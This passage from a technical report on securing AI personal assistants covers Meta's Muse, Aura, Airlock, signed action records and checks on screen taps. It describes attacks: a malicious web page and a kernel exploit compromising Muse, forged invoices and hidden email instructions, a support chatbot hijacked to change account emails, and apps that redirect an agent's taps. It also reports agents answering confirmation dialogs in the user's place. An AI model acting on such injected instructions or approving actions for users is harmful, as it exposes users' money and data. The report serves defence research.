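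*AOHP* (2026) describes a modified version of Android meant to restore some separation while keeping automation. It hides sensitive data from the assistant, tracks where the data goes and checks it at system boundaries. The approach has worked in one security case study. It depends on accurate descriptions of what each app's functions do, and on approval requests that users can understand and that don't constantly interrupt them.

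### Muse's permission checker and the NebuSec findings

Muse is a useful test case for internal boundaries because Meta described its boundaries publicly and outside researchers then attacked them. Each user's assistant runs on its own virtual machine, a software-based computer that shares physical hardware with others. According to Meta, a separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine, isolated from Muse at the system level, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Passwords and payment details go into secure storage, which lets Muse use them without reading them.

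Muse can only propose an action, and Sentinel decides whether to allow it, block it or ask the user. In principle, this is the separation a safe assistant needs between proposing an action and authorising it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that permissions can be as narrow as a single transaction. Meta doesn't ask again about previously authorised, lower-risk tasks, because people who must approve every small step may start approving by reflex. SiliconANGLE adds that Sentinel compares outgoing traffic with existing policies.

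In November 2026 the security firm NebuSec reported a way to bypass these defences. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes how the researchers' code ran inside the assistant's environment when Muse processed a malicious web page. A weakness in Sentinel then let them send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. Finally, flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, gave them full control of the user's virtual machine, including the credentials hidden from Muse.

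The researchers worked in a contained environment, and Meta patched all the reported flaws before publication. There was no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws against real users. NebuSec did not reach the host computer or any other user's machine, so the outermost boundary held in this test.

The inner boundaries failed together because they depended on the same kernel. Keeping passwords out of the model's view protects against a web page that tricks the model into revealing them, but not against an attacker who controls the operating system underneath both the model and the password store. Sentinel had also leaked data before the kernel was compromised, which shows that a checker can have exploitable bugs of its own.

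The attackers could also have changed the data Muse had stored about its user. If they had replaced the plumber's account number, patching the software would not have restored the right one, and Muse might have proposed a payment to the wrong account weeks later. Recovery from such an attack therefore has to include correcting the assistant's stored data.

The boundary between users' machines had also needed repair. UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch* relays a 404 Media report that Meta's engineers found and fixed several flaws in the weeks before launch. At least one could have let an ordinary user escape the virtual machine and reach confidential internal databases. An unnamed employee called the result hasty. That is only one person's view, but 404 Media also saw internal messages about the rush.

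By early November, Meta's reward programme had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings on Muse. Like OpenClaw's vulnerability count, the number of findings partly reflects how hard people were looking, and assistants without such a programme may have more undiscovered flaws.

### Moving credentials and checks further away

A stronger arrangement keeps passwords and the software that checks outgoing requests off the machine where the agent works. Microsoft's *security overview* describes an agent service that runs tools in their own small virtual machine and uses two separate services to manage credentials and validate all outgoing requests. If a malicious document compromises the machine that opens it, the attacker still has to break into another service to copy a password.

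*Airlock* (2026) assumes that the attacker has already escaped the agent's sandbox and controls the kernel beneath it, as NebuSec did. It puts the policy checks and the audit log in a second virtual machine with its own kernel. This second machine is confidential, meaning that the processor shields its memory even from the computer that hosts it. The agent's machine can send any request, but the second machine controls which files and network connections it can access. The design also assumes that the host may be working with the attacker, so it addresses part of the cloud problem.

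Even perfect isolation only prevents credentials from being copied, and holder-bound tokens have the same limit. In a typical design, the agent sends a request without a password, and a separate service adds the password before passing the request on. If the service does this for every request addressed to the bank, it will add the password to an attacker's transfer as well as to the 40-euro payment to the plumber. *Airlock* therefore excludes misuse of authorised remote services from its guarantees.

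To stop that misuse, a check has to examine the payment's content. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) observes that sandboxes can block traffic to a particular server but cannot enforce a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, because those rules depend on what the organisation or user wants. It recommends combining a sandbox with a separate authorisation check before each action. Single-use credentials also help. For online purchases, Muse can pay through Link, a service that generates a one-time-use card. A thief who copies the number after the purchase gains little, but the card does not ensure that the agent bought the right thing.

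### One restricted agent per app

Aura, which Zou and colleagues propose as an alternative to assistants like Doubao, splits the assistant into parts so that none controls everything. A System Agent interprets the user's request and plans the steps, but cannot operate other companies' apps. Each app supplies its own App Agent, which runs in a sandbox and receives only the details its task requires. A privileged component, the Agent Kernel, carries all messages between agents and checks each against the sender's permissions.

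To pay the plumber, the System Agent would ask the mail app's agent for the invoice, then pass the amount and account number to the bank's agent. If a malicious email took over the mail agent, the attacker could falsify the invoice but could not open the banking app, because the mail agent lacks permission. In Doubao, the component that reads the email can also tap buttons in the banking app.

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with Doubao on MobileSafetyBench, a set of test tasks for phone agents. Attacks succeeded in 4.4% of high-risk tasks with Aura. For Doubao, the paper gives about 40% in its abstract and over 50% in its introduction without explaining the difference, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, though it is large on either figure. Aura also completed 94.3% of low-risk tasks, against roughly 75% for Doubao, so the added security did not reduce usefulness in this test.

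The comparison is between two whole systems, so the headline figures do not show how much the division into restricted agents contributed. Aura's agents exchange structured data, while Doubao has to interpret a screen, and this difference alone could account for much of the gain in reliability. The figures are also weak evidence about the many apps whose developers supply no agent. An attack success rate of 4.4%, or about one in 23, is still far too high for payments if nothing else checks the order.

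Aura limits the System Agent to a fixed set of permissions, but a compromised System Agent would still be dangerous. Its job includes asking the bank's agent to make payments, so its permissions may allow a payment to the wrong account. The bank's agent, or the bank itself, still has to verify that the user confirmed that specific payment.

### Checking who is calling and what code is running

These restrictions work only if the system can identify the program making each request. Many attacks on caller checks succeed because the system accepts a name or label that the caller supplies. Aura's Agent Kernel instead looks up the calling process in the operating system's own records. It issues each agent a session token and rejects that token if it comes from any other process, so a game that copied the assistant's token could not use it. The token also stops working when the agent restarts.

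Each agent also has a signed identity card that ties it to its developer, its app's code signature and the user's account, and limits what it may request. A central registry checks each request for a card against platform rules before issuing it, and could refuse, for example, to let a calculator use the camera. This would make counterfeit apps like the fake WeChat much harder to pass off as real, if the registry is careful about whom it certifies.

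Identity checks do not stop confused deputy attacks. If an email tricks an assistant into paying a criminal, the assistant still passes every check because it is the genuine program.

Code signing lets a device confirm that software comes from a known developer and that nobody has altered it. With secure boot, the device does this at startup, and each stage verifies the next before running it. In Aura, the Agent Kernel does not load if its code fails this check, and the phone then offers no agent functions. Attestation lets other computers check the device's code too. The device's secure hardware signs a statement of which code the device has loaded, and a bank can require this statement before accepting orders.

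These methods would catch an attacker who replaced the assistant's program with an altered one. They would not have stopped the malicious web page that compromised Muse, because that attack began with data that genuine software processed. *Airlock* says that attestation does not prove that an agent is honest or that the software is still uncompromised after the measurement. Attestation also gives little protection against a compromised cloud service, because properly signed code on the phone will carry out the attacker's instructions if it normally obeys the server. If the attacker also holds the developer's signing key, even a malicious update will look genuine.

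### Declared permissions for tools

Many assistants get new abilities from tools written by other people. Most connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The program that provides a tool, called an MCP server, often runs on the user's own computer, where it usually inherits all the assistant's privileges. A tool for looking up addresses may therefore be able to read the user's private files.

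*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind Android's app permissions to an assistant's tools. Each tool has a manifest that lists the files, network addresses and secrets it needs, and a separate program blocks access to everything else. In the paper's example, a map tool containing hidden code for contacting an attacker's server can reach the map service but not the attacker's address. The model doesn't control these restrictions, so instructions hidden in a web page can't lift them by manipulating the model.

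The researchers collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and found that software could write most manifests from a tool's source code. They sent 96 of these manifests to the tools' developers. Those who replied confirmed that AgentBound's vocabulary covered every capability their tools needed, and 80.9% of the manifests were correct without changes. AgentBound also blocked most of the threats from several malicious servers, adding an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

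These results are encouraging for a defence that requires no changes to existing tools, but nearly a fifth of the manifests needed correction. A manifest that is too narrow breaks the tool, and one that is too broad leaves a gap in the protection. Automatic generation is also risky because it records what a program does, even if the program shouldn't do it. If the source code already contacts a criminal's server, the manifest could list that address and a careless reviewer could approve it.

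Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound cannot prevent misuse that stays within a tool's permissions. A payment tool needs to contact the bank, but a manifest that allows this also allows a payment to the wrong person. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes narrowing this gap by recalculating permissions for each tool call, based partly on where the inputs came from. An account number taken from an email could then trigger tighter restrictions than one the user had typed, although an account number from a legitimate emailed invoice would trigger them too.

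### When the operating system is compromised

On an ordinary device, all these defences rely on the operating system. It separates the apps, identifies callers, enforces the tools' manifests and displays the approval screen. An attacker who controls the operating system can read the assistant's memory, pose as any program and inject whatever input an app expects.

Aura shows how hard it is to avoid depending on the main operating system. Its Agent Kernel runs with hardware protection, and its trusted keys are meant to survive a compromise of that operating system. But Aura identifies callers from the operating system's records. An attacker who could rewrite those records could presumably make a hostile process look like the legitimate assistant without changing the Agent Kernel's code.

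*Airlock* runs its checks on another machine so that they still work if the agent's operating system is compromised. It would fail if an attacker took over the checking machine or broke the processor's protection. It is built for agents that run in virtual machines, so a phone assistant that taps through the user's own apps would need a different arrangement.

Once an attacker has had control of a device's operating system, the user cannot safely rely on that device to undo the damage. Using a compromised phone to disconnect the assistant may only appear to work, because the attacker controls what the screen displays. The user should use another device to ask the bank to cancel the assistant's access. eWEEK advises organisations to find out in advance where an assistant's tokens are stored, what they permit and how quickly someone can revoke them.

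## Stopping a different action from being swapped in

An approved payment can be changed into a different one without anyone breaking into the phone. After the user approves 40 euros for the plumber, several programs handle the order before the bank executes it. If the order changes during this check-to-use gap, the bank makes a different payment from the one the user approved.

Substitution can also happen when the assistant controls the screen. The assistant looks at the display, works out where to tap, and taps several seconds later. By then a different button may be in that position. A tap is much harder to protect than a payment order because it doesn't include an amount or payee.

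### The action record, field by field

Das lists 30 possible fields for an action record but does not require all of them for every kind of action. The guiding rule is that changing any detail that matters must invalidate the authority. Nine fields would be enough for the plumber's payment.

| Field | Value | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Single bank transfer | A standing order instead of one payment |
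| Amount | 4,000 cents | A larger payment |
| Currency | Euro | 40 units of a more valuable currency |
| Object | Invoice 2041 | A payment towards a different bill |
| Source account | The user's current account | Money leaving the savings account |
| Destination | The plumber's account number | Money going to someone else |
| Requester | This assistant on this phone | Another program using the approval |
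| Enforcement point | The bank's payment server | Use of the approval at another service |
| Expiry | 14:05, five minutes after approval | A payment the user no longer expects |

The digest of this record is

d = H(canonical record)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces any input to 256 bits. The canonical record is the record written in one fixed form. When the user approves the payment, a component that the assistant cannot influence computes d, and the user's device signs it. When the order arrives, the bank fills in the same nine fields from the order it is about to execute and computes a second digest, d′. It pays only if the signature is valid and d′ equals d.

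If someone changes the amount from 40 to 400 euros on the way, the bank hashes a record that contains 40,000 cents. SHA-256 gives an unrelated result when even one character changes, so d′ does not match d and the bank refuses the order. Nobody knows a practical way to find a 400-euro record that has the old digest. Sending a new digest with the altered order also fails, because the attacker has no key to sign it.

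*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway of this kind. It runs on a separate machine, stores the action record and displays it on the user's phone. The phone then signs a message containing the digest and a nonce, using a passkey (the kind of key that lets people sign in without a password). If the assistant then submits different arguments, the gateway refuses. If the arguments match, the gateway executes its own stored copy, so altering the assistant's version has no effect. In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attack cases from AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks for agents, the gateway stopped substitution, while approvals that were not tied to a specific action allowed it every time.

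The digest does not show what the user saw. A passkey signs it without displaying the payment, so a false screen could trick the user into signing a different payment. Kodathala and colleagues therefore generate the approval screen from the record and put the assistant's own explanation in a box marked as untrusted. They tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers, as models already do in some deployed systems. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the assistant's description and 98% when they read the generated screen. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study did not test human approvers, so it does not show how often people would notice a wrong amount.

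European payment rules already apply this idea to two of the nine fields. For a remote payment, the authentication code must depend on the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code. A bank that complies has much of what it needs, but the requirement does not cover the invoice number or the source account.

### One encoding, with nothing left out

The phone and the bank compute their digests separately, often with software written in different programming languages. One program might write the amount as 40 and the other as 40.00, or one might put the currency before the amount. Both versions describe the same payment, but their digests differ, so the bank refuses a legitimate order. A canonical encoding prevents this by fixing the order of the fields, the spacing and the form of numbers.

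Kodathala and colleagues use a published standard, RFC 8785, for this purpose. They found that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit departs from it by writing decimal numbers in the style of one programming language. For three of five sample numbers, a checker written in another language would compute a different digest. The toolkit fails closed, so a mismatch would make it refuse the action rather than allow a wrong one. Storing money as a whole number of cents avoids the problem.

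The danger is greater when two different payments have the same encoding, because they then have the same digest and the bank cannot tell them apart. Joining fields without separators can cause this. An amount of 40 followed by the reference 0123 gives 400123, and so does an amount of 400 followed by the reference 123. Labelling and separating every field in the encoding removes the ambiguity.

Anyone who handles the order can change a field that the record leaves out. If the record omits the destination, the digest is the same for the plumber's account and a criminal's, and the bank's check succeeds for both. DPoP signatures don't cover a request's body, so the body can be changed in the same way.

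An attacker could also add an optional field that the designer of the record did not know about but the bank's software may understand. This would change the order without changing the digest. The defence is to accept only fields on a fixed list. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built refuses any argument that a tool has not declared. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, also rejects unknown fields and fields that nobody has classified. Even specialists make mistakes when writing these lists. When Santos-Grueiro audited the policies for 24 kinds of action, covering 149 fields, the first pass found 18 problems, nine of them severe. In some cases the policy had missed content that could itself cause an effect, and in others it accepted approval in ordinary prose.

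Many of the frameworks that developers use to build assistants do not reliably tie an approval to an exact action. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten and could measure this property in eight. Three tied the approval to the exact action. One resisted changes made through its normal interface but not changes to its stored session data. In the other four, the action could change after approval, although one of these gaps was minor. Agno still had the flaw in the latest release tested, which was newer than the versions an earlier report had listed. These results describe default behaviour, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. A buyer should still ask for a demonstration in which someone changes an argument after approval and the system blocks the action.

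### When the order is a web form

An assistant working in a browser often acts by submitting a form, and the browser can read the form's fields before sending them. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) builds the approval prompt from those fields and ignores the button's label, which the web page controls. The browser displays the prompt outside the page, where the page cannot alter it. When the user accepts, the browser stores the recipient and the amount, then compares them with the outgoing request at the moment of sending. If either has changed, the browser cancels the action and asks again.

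In a benchmark of 24 scenarios, this defence reduced the attack success rate from between 68% and 100%, depending on the language model, to zero. The assistants completed 78% of legitimate tasks, and the defence did not wrongly block any. However, a program stood in for the user, and a real person might approve a request that the program declined. Irshad and colleagues leave the most important test for substitution, a systematic one against pages that change maliciously, to future work.

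The final comparison ignores differences of form that should not matter, such as capital letters in a recipient's address, and compares amounts by their digits. If that means dropping the decimal point, 40.00 and 4000 would be treated as equal. Converting both amounts to whole cents before comparing them would be safer.

### Why a tap can land in the wrong app

Many assistants press a button on a phone by sending Android a position on the screen, such as 540 pixels from the left and 1,800 from the top. Android delivers the tap to whatever occupies that position when the tap arrives. The position does not identify an app, and the assistants cannot add a condition such as "only if this is still the banking app". *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a root cause of misdirected taps. Developers favour positions because they work in almost any app, whereas the internal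 names of buttons are often missing or inconsistent.

A person who sees the screen change can usually stop in time. An assistant works from a screenshot and does not look again until it has acted. If it takes the screenshot at time T₁ and taps at time T₂, a change of screen at time T redirects the tap only when

T₁ < T < T₂

A screen change can redirect the assistant's tap only if it happens after the assistant looks at the screen and before the tap lands. The assistant's reasoning may be correct for the screen it saw, so training it to resist malicious instructions does not help. This can also happen without an attacker. In one example from the paper, a phone call comes in just as an assistant is about to send a message, and its tap answers the call.

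Qian and colleagues tested whether a malicious app could cause this deliberately. Their app had none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous. While the agent was reasoning, the app brought another app to the front, which Android ordinarily allows, and the agent's planned tap landed on that other app. They tried the attack on six widely used open-source agents with 15 tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app, deleting files and buying something online.

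| Agent | Tasks on which the attack succeeded | Average gap between screenshot and tap |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 15 of 15 | 10.96 to 15.43 seconds |
| Droidrun | 15 of 15 | 10.95 to 11.98 seconds |
| mobile-use | 14 of 14 it supported | 9.90 to 11.19 seconds |
| mobiagent | 13 of 14 it supported | 5.50 to 5.58 seconds |
| AutoGLM | 13 of 15 | 4.18 to 5.18 seconds |
| AppAgent | 10 of 15 | Not reported |

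Each gap is an average over ten runs, and the range covers three tasks. Even the shortest, 4.18 seconds, is more than enough time for a phone to switch apps.

Redirecting a single action worked every time against all six agents. Attacks that needed several actions were less consistent. All five failed attacks on AppAgent were of this kind, and attacks on mobiagent failed only when the goal was to delete all files. In separate reliability tests, one stage that longer attacks depend on succeeded every time with three agents but only 45.7% of the time with two others. The online purchase attack succeeded against three of the four agents that supported the purchase. Confirmation dialogs were an unreliable safeguard when the agent answered them instead of the person.

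The 100% figure applies only after a user has installed the malicious app and asked the agent to do something in it, so it does not measure how often phones are attacked. The attacker could also prepare in advance on a similar phone. The researchers ran most tests on one phone model and did not test commercial assistants such as Gemini or Doubao. But the attack works because there is a delay and because taps are not tied to a specific app, so any assistant with both weaknesses is exposed unless its maker has added a check. Gemini's separate virtual window might make it harder for another app to appear under a tap, but the study provides no evidence either way.

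Restricting an agent to a list of permitted apps, a common precaution, did not stop the attack, because the agent treated the unexpected app as a mistake to correct and carried on with its task. Another common precaution, making the agent reason for longer before acting, made the problem worse by giving the screen more time to change. A slow safety check should therefore finish before the assistant takes its final screenshot.

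Desktop computers have the same problem. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured ten tasks on a Linux desktop and found an average gap of 6.51 seconds, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23.

### Looking again before the tap

Qian and colleagues explain why three existing kinds of defence miss the attack, but they do not test a remedy of their own. Malware scanners look for harmful code, and all 67 scanning engines on VirusTotal passed the test app because it contained none that they recognised. Detectors for deceptive screen overlays find nothing because both apps are fully visible. Filters for malicious instructions also find nothing because the text the agent reads is harmless. Qian and colleagues conclude that new mechanisms must keep the context intact from the agent's observation to its action.

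The simplest defence is for the assistant to check the screen again just before it taps. *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, which examined third-party Android agents, proposes comparing the foreground activity (roughly, the app screen in use) before and after each action and taking a new screenshot if it differs. Only the check before the tap can prevent a wrong action, because the later check can stop the assistant from continuing in the wrong place but cannot reverse a payment already made.

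Xu built and tested a more thorough version for desktops. Immediately before a click, it takes a new screenshot and compares the area around the target with the earlier image. It then compares the rest of the screen and checks the list of open windows. If anything has changed too much, it cancels the click. It stopped all 180 trials of two kinds of swap, one using notifications and dialogs and the other bringing a hidden window to the front. The checks added less than a tenth of a second per action. No single comparison caught every swap. For example, a hidden window was already in the list of open windows, so only the comparison of the area around the target detected it.

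The same defence cancelled only one of 45 clicks when the attack changed the inside of a web page without altering its appearance, and it cancelled that one because of an unrelated flicker. In the other trials, the assistant clicked what looked like the right button and the page sent the order elsewhere. The defence compares images, so it cannot detect changes that are not visible in them. These cases need a check of the form's contents, like the one that Irshad and colleagues use.

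It is also unclear how often the defence would raise false alarms. It raised none in 30 ordinary trials, but it cancels a click when as little as 0.2% of the screen has changed. Videos or animated advertisements playing on a desktop would probably exceed that often. On a phone, checking which app is in front would be less sensitive to such movement, but it would miss a change to an amount within the same app.

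Checking the screen again before the tap also shortens the time available for a swap but doesn't eliminate it. If the check finishes a tenth of a second before the tap, a swap in that tenth of a second still works. An attacker will find that much harder to time than a swap within several seconds, but may eventually succeed if able to try repeatedly.

### Tying the tap to a window, or not tapping at all

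Only the component that delivers the tap can close the gap completely. The assistant would send the position with the app and window it expects, and the operating system would deliver the tap only if that window still occupied the position. Because the system would check and deliver in one step, nothing could change in between. Das proposes a rule of this kind for agents that operate computers. Each step with an outside effect would need authority for a specific app, type of action (such as clicking or typing) and target. The component that injects the input would verify this authority immediately before injecting it.

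This would have stopped Qian and colleagues' cross-app attack, since the tap would have named the malicious app's window while another app was in front. It requires a change to the operating system, so an assistant's developer cannot add it alone. It also does not stop every substitution. The banking app's window is still the same window if the amount in it changes from 40 to 400, and a fake banking app has its own window, which an assistant could name believing the app is real.

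App functions avoid this problem because the assistant doesn't need to tap the screen. When it calls a payment function, the call names the app and the function and passes the amount and payee as values, so it doesn't matter which app is on the screen. The call also gives the receiving app what it needs to build an action record and check the digest. If a banking app offers such a function, an assistant should use it instead of the screen, and the screen must not remain open as an unguarded alternative.

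A function call can come from the expected app and still contain the wrong values. Ahn and Lee (2026), in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, point out that Android verifies which app is calling but not where the values came from. A payee the user typed and one the assistant copied from an advertisement arrive under the same caller identity.

If a tap lands in the wrong place during a payment, the bank's check still limits the damage. Many other actions, such as deleting photos, sending a text message or changing a phone's settings, can take effect without any outside party that could compare them with an approval. They therefore depend much more on the operating system to ensure that the tap lands in the right place.

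### When the order stays the same but its meaning changes

An order can match its record exactly and still do something the user did not approve. Suppose the user lets the assistant send the plumber a document called "agreed quote", and the record includes the file name and recipient but not the document's contents. If someone edits the document before it is sent, the order still matches the record, but the plumber receives different terms.

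Ahn and Lee distinguish two ways to handle this. With a fixed snapshot, the system stores the selected content at the time of approval and sends that copy, even if the original changes. With live content, the system sends whatever the document contains when the message goes out, so a change requires a new approval. Their prototype uses snapshots for text that a user selects in a browser and shares through an app function. It is an early design that simulates the approval screen and stores messages in memory instead of sending them.

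Snapshots suit content that the user has read and wants to send unchanged, but not facts that have to be current. A snapshot of the invoice would still show the 40-euro total even if the plumber had since cancelled the invoice or the user had already paid it by hand. The system needs to recheck such facts at commit, when the service makes the change permanent. A common method is to give each item a version number. If the user approves paying version 3 of the invoice, the service that holds the invoice completes the action only if version 3 is still current. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) makes commit conditional on rechecking the exact request and the service's current state, using a version number or a lock.

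The service must recheck the version and make the change in one indivisible operation. If it makes the payment even a moment after the recheck, a smaller check-to-use gap remains. The recheck also works only for facts the service controls. The bank can recheck the balance and its own payment records, but it has no access to the plumber's invoicing system, so its information about the invoice's status may still be slightly out of date.

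### Binding every permission to one manifest

A matching digest shows that nobody changed the order after approval, but not that each value in it was allowed to be there or that the permissions behind the action belong together. For example, an assistant might combine a payee the user accepted for one payment with the permission the user gave for another. Santos-Grueiro designed Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) to prevent this.

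CXI records each proposed action in one canonical manifest, which serves the same purpose as an action record. A gate then checks three kinds of authority. The value in each protected field must come from a source that is allowed to fill that field, trusted code must have authorised the exact effect, and the action must be permitted at this time and this number of times. All three must refer to the same manifest, so an assistant cannot combine permissions meant for different actions to make a valid one. The manifest also covers the acting user, the policy version and the relevant system state, and a change to any of these alters its digest. If everything matches, the gate uses up the permission and allows one execution.

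These rules would let a validated account number from the plumber's email fill the destination field, but the email could not determine the action, mark the payment as approved or cause a second transfer. This is more useful than trusting the email or ignoring it, because the assistant needs the account number to do its job.

The tests suggest that all three kinds of authority are necessary. In 192 cases, a check of only the request's format let unauthorised actions through every time, while CXI blocked them all and allowed the legitimate ones. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, three designs that each lacked part of CXI blocked 12, 10 and 8. The full system blocked all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions.

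In 400 live tasks on code repositories, Santos-Grueiro observed no action that escaped the checks, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the remaining 169, 73 failed because the system could not parse the agent's output and 61 because the proposed effect was not authorised. In the other 35, the agent carried out an authorised action but did not complete the task. The security checks caused only some of these failures, but a completion rate of 58% would frustrate people who expect an assistant to pay their bills.

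CXI relies on correct policies, an uncompromised host and a gate that cannot be bypassed. It does not check whether an authorised action is a good idea. It also requires an action's effect to be known in advance. If the assistant pays the plumber through the banking app's screen, the bank's server may be the first component that can fill in a complete manifest.

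## Stopping actions and data from being sent to the wrong destination

If the account number was already wrong when the user approved a payment, the payment order can match its manifest in every field and still send money to a criminal. An attacker can redirect an action or data by influencing just one of the lookups that determine where it goes.

An attacker may change the account that receives a 40-euro payment to a plumber, or divert the assistant's own traffic so that the user's voice recordings or credentials reach a hostile server. A login meant for the assistant can also end up in a different app when one app hands over to another. Checking the payee protects only the payment. The developer must protect the assistant's traffic, and safe logins depend on the app, the operating system and the login server.

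### When the invoice names the wrong account

When a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's emailed invoice, an attacker can hide an instruction in the email to pay a different account. This works only if the model obeys the instruction. The attacker can also forge the invoice so that it gives the attacker's account number as the plumber's. An assistant that ignores every hidden instruction will still copy that number, as office staff have long done with forged invoices.

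Software that detects malicious instructions therefore covers only part of the problem. It has almost nothing to detect in an invoice that is ordinary except for a false account number. According to eWEEK, Meta paid $90,000 for the discovery that a web page could imitate messages from Muse's own browsing tool and cause the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta reports that its detectors now catch the original attack and 100 variations of it, but this is weak evidence that they would catch new attacks, and the disclosure includes no independent test or false-alarm rate.

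The digest doesn't help either, because it protects whatever account number the user approved. The bank would even refuse the order if anyone corrected the number on the way.

The system should therefore take the destination from a source that the attacker cannot write to. If the user has paid the plumber before, the bank's list of saved payees is a good source. The assistant can ask the bank to pay the saved payee and take only the amount and the reference from the invoice. If the invoice gives a different account number, the system should treat the difference as a warning and not update the saved details. The assistant's own memory is a poor source. TechRadar reports that the NebuSec researchers could alter what Muse had stored about its user.

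A first payment is harder to protect because there is no saved payee. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer, and warn the payer if they differ. This catches a criminal who puts the plumber's name above someone else's account number, but not one who has opened an account in a similar name. The payer can also go ahead despite the warning. The warning must reach the user, but an assistant operating the banking app's screen may dismiss it as a routine step in its task. For a large first payment, the user can also call the plumber on a number that did not come from the same email.

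Saved destinations need protection too, since whoever changes one redirects everything sent there later. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) describes such an attack on Meta's support assistant, which ran on the company's own servers. Attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to change the email address on an account and then requesting a password reset. Meta later said that over 20,000 accounts were stolen (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*). The assistant accepted a new destination from people who had no right to set one, so the attackers needed no hidden instructions. A bank should ask for at least as much proof before changing the plumber's saved account number as it does before a payment. It should also notify the user through contact details that the same request cannot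 change.

### Permissions that last for one task

Limiting what the assistant may do during a task can stop many hidden instructions without detecting them. The prototype by Cai and colleagues, which blocked an emailed instruction to send out private messages, is called AgentSentry. It ties permissions to the user's current task instead of to the assistant. When the user gives a command, one component turns it into a structured description of the task, and another builds a temporary policy from ready-made templates. Each rule in the policy has the form

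(agent, resource, operation, context) → allow or deny

AgentSentry intercepts every action the agent attempts and denies it unless a rule in the current policy allows it. Each rule specifies a resource, which can be as narrow as email from one sender, and a context, which links the rule to one task so that the permission expires when the task ends.

In the demonstration, AgentSentry's policy let the agent read email only from the domain of the app it was registering for, and only for a short time. The limit on senders did not help, because the hostile instruction was in the same email as the genuine verification code. The attack failed because no rule allowed the agent to send email. AgentSentry had also built the policy at the start of the task, so the email could not influence it.

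Paying the plumber is harder to protect because, as with AgentBound's manifests, a rule that allows any transfer also allows a transfer to the criminal. A rule that names the account is much safer, but the system then has to know the right account before the assistant opens the invoice. Task-based permissions can prevent the assistant from forwarding the user's email during a payment, but they don't determine whom it should pay.

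Cai and colleagues' three-page workshop paper includes only one demonstration, and they did not test a task that requires a payment or an outgoing message. The demonstration does not show how often the system would misread a request and write the wrong policy, or how often it would block a legitimate step. Ready-made templates also suit common tasks better than unusual ones. The idea is still worth adopting, because most tasks need only a few of the assistant's powers.

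### Showing the user who will be paid

The user is often the last person who can notice a wrong recipient, but only if the approval screen shows the destination the system will use. For an invoice payment, the screen should show the name the bank holds for the account, the account number and the amount. Repeating the name on the invoice doesn't help, because a forger will have written the name of someone the user expects to pay, such as their plumber. A component that the assistant cannot influence should fetch these details and display the screen.

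Most people cannot recognise a payee by account number, even when the screen shows it accurately. A German account number has 22 characters, and hardly anyone memorises their plumber's. A comparison with earlier payments is easier to judge. The screen could state that the user has never paid this account, that the last payment to the plumber went to a different one, and that the new number came from an email received today. A user who would never notice two changed digits may well stop the payment after reading this.

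Other actions need their own version of this screen. For an email, it should show the full address, because senders can choose any display name. For a message, it should show the phone number or account behind the contact's name. For a shared file, it should show who will be able to open the file, which may be anyone with the link.

The system should interrupt people when a destination is new or has changed, and keep payments to saved payees quick, so that people don't approve requests by reflex. It is unclear how often they would then notice a wrong payee, because neither Kodathala and colleagues nor Irshad and colleagues tested their approval prompts on people.

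### How redirected dictation exposed Muse accounts

Redirecting the assistant's own traffic can give an attacker far more than one payment. Meta released a Mac app for Muse on 17 September 2026, nine days after launching the assistant. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the app can use local files, messages, notes and calendars with the user's permission, and that it keeps running after the user closes its window. Users can also dictate commands. *Meta Just Patched a Major Zero-Day Vulnerability in Its Muse AI Assistant* (Gil, 2026) reports that Muse sent this audio to Meta's servers for transcription instead of processing it on the Mac.

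On 21 September, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher and founder of the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, disclosed that another program on the Mac could redirect the audio. The app took the address of its transcription server from an undocumented setting, which any program running under the user's account could change without asking macOS for a special permission. If an attacker's program changed the setting, the app would send the user's next dictated command to the attacker's server, together with the authentication token that controls the user's Muse account.

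With this token, the attacker could give Muse orders as if they came from the user. Columbus reports that Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it. TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* reports that other demonstrations wrote malicious files to the Mac's disk and took photos, often without any sign that even an alert user would notice. It quotes Wardle telling Ars Technica that an attacker no longer needs to write elaborate Mac malware and can "just leverage the AI assistant itself".

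The attacker did not need new permissions, because Muse already had them. NTV's *Meta’nın yapay zeka asistanında kritik açık* (2026) points out that the resulting actions could appear to the operating system to come from the trusted Muse app. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, since macOS had prompted the user to approve camera access for Muse but not for the program sending Muse commands.

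TechRadar lists three preconditions for the attack: the attacker has local access to the Mac, the user dictates commands, and the user has connected Muse to other apps. The attacker needs only the first two to capture the token. The connected apps determine how much the attacker can do with it.

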